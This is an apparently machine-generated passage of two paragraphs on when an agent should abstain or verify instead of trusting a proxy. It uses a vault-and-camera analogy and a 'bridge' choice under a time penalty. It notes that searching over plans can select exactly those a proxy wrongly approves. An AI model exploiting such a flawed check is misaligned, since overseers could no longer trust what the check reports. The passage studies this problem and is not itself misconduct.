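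If the agent abstains, someone has to check the vault or do without the plan. If a wrongly approved plan would cost the owner a million dollars and sending a guard costs a thousand, the agent should send the guard whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1 percent. A proxy is acceptable below that threshold, for example in a routine inventory when nobody has touched the camera. Using a proxy to choose plans is much harder to justify, because the search may pick out exactly the plans that the proxy wrongly approves.

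Whether a time penalty biases the choice of bridge depends on which other bridges the engineers could have used. If they had time to run a slower, more accurate bridge but the penalty made them choose a less accurate one, the penalty biased the choice, even though neither bridge was exact. If no feasible bridge does better than guessing, the penalty isn't the reason the exact bridge was excluded, because the engineers couldn't have run it under any rule. In that case, a bridge that gives confident answers is overconfident, and the remedy is to make it abstain, because reducing the time penalty wouldn't help.
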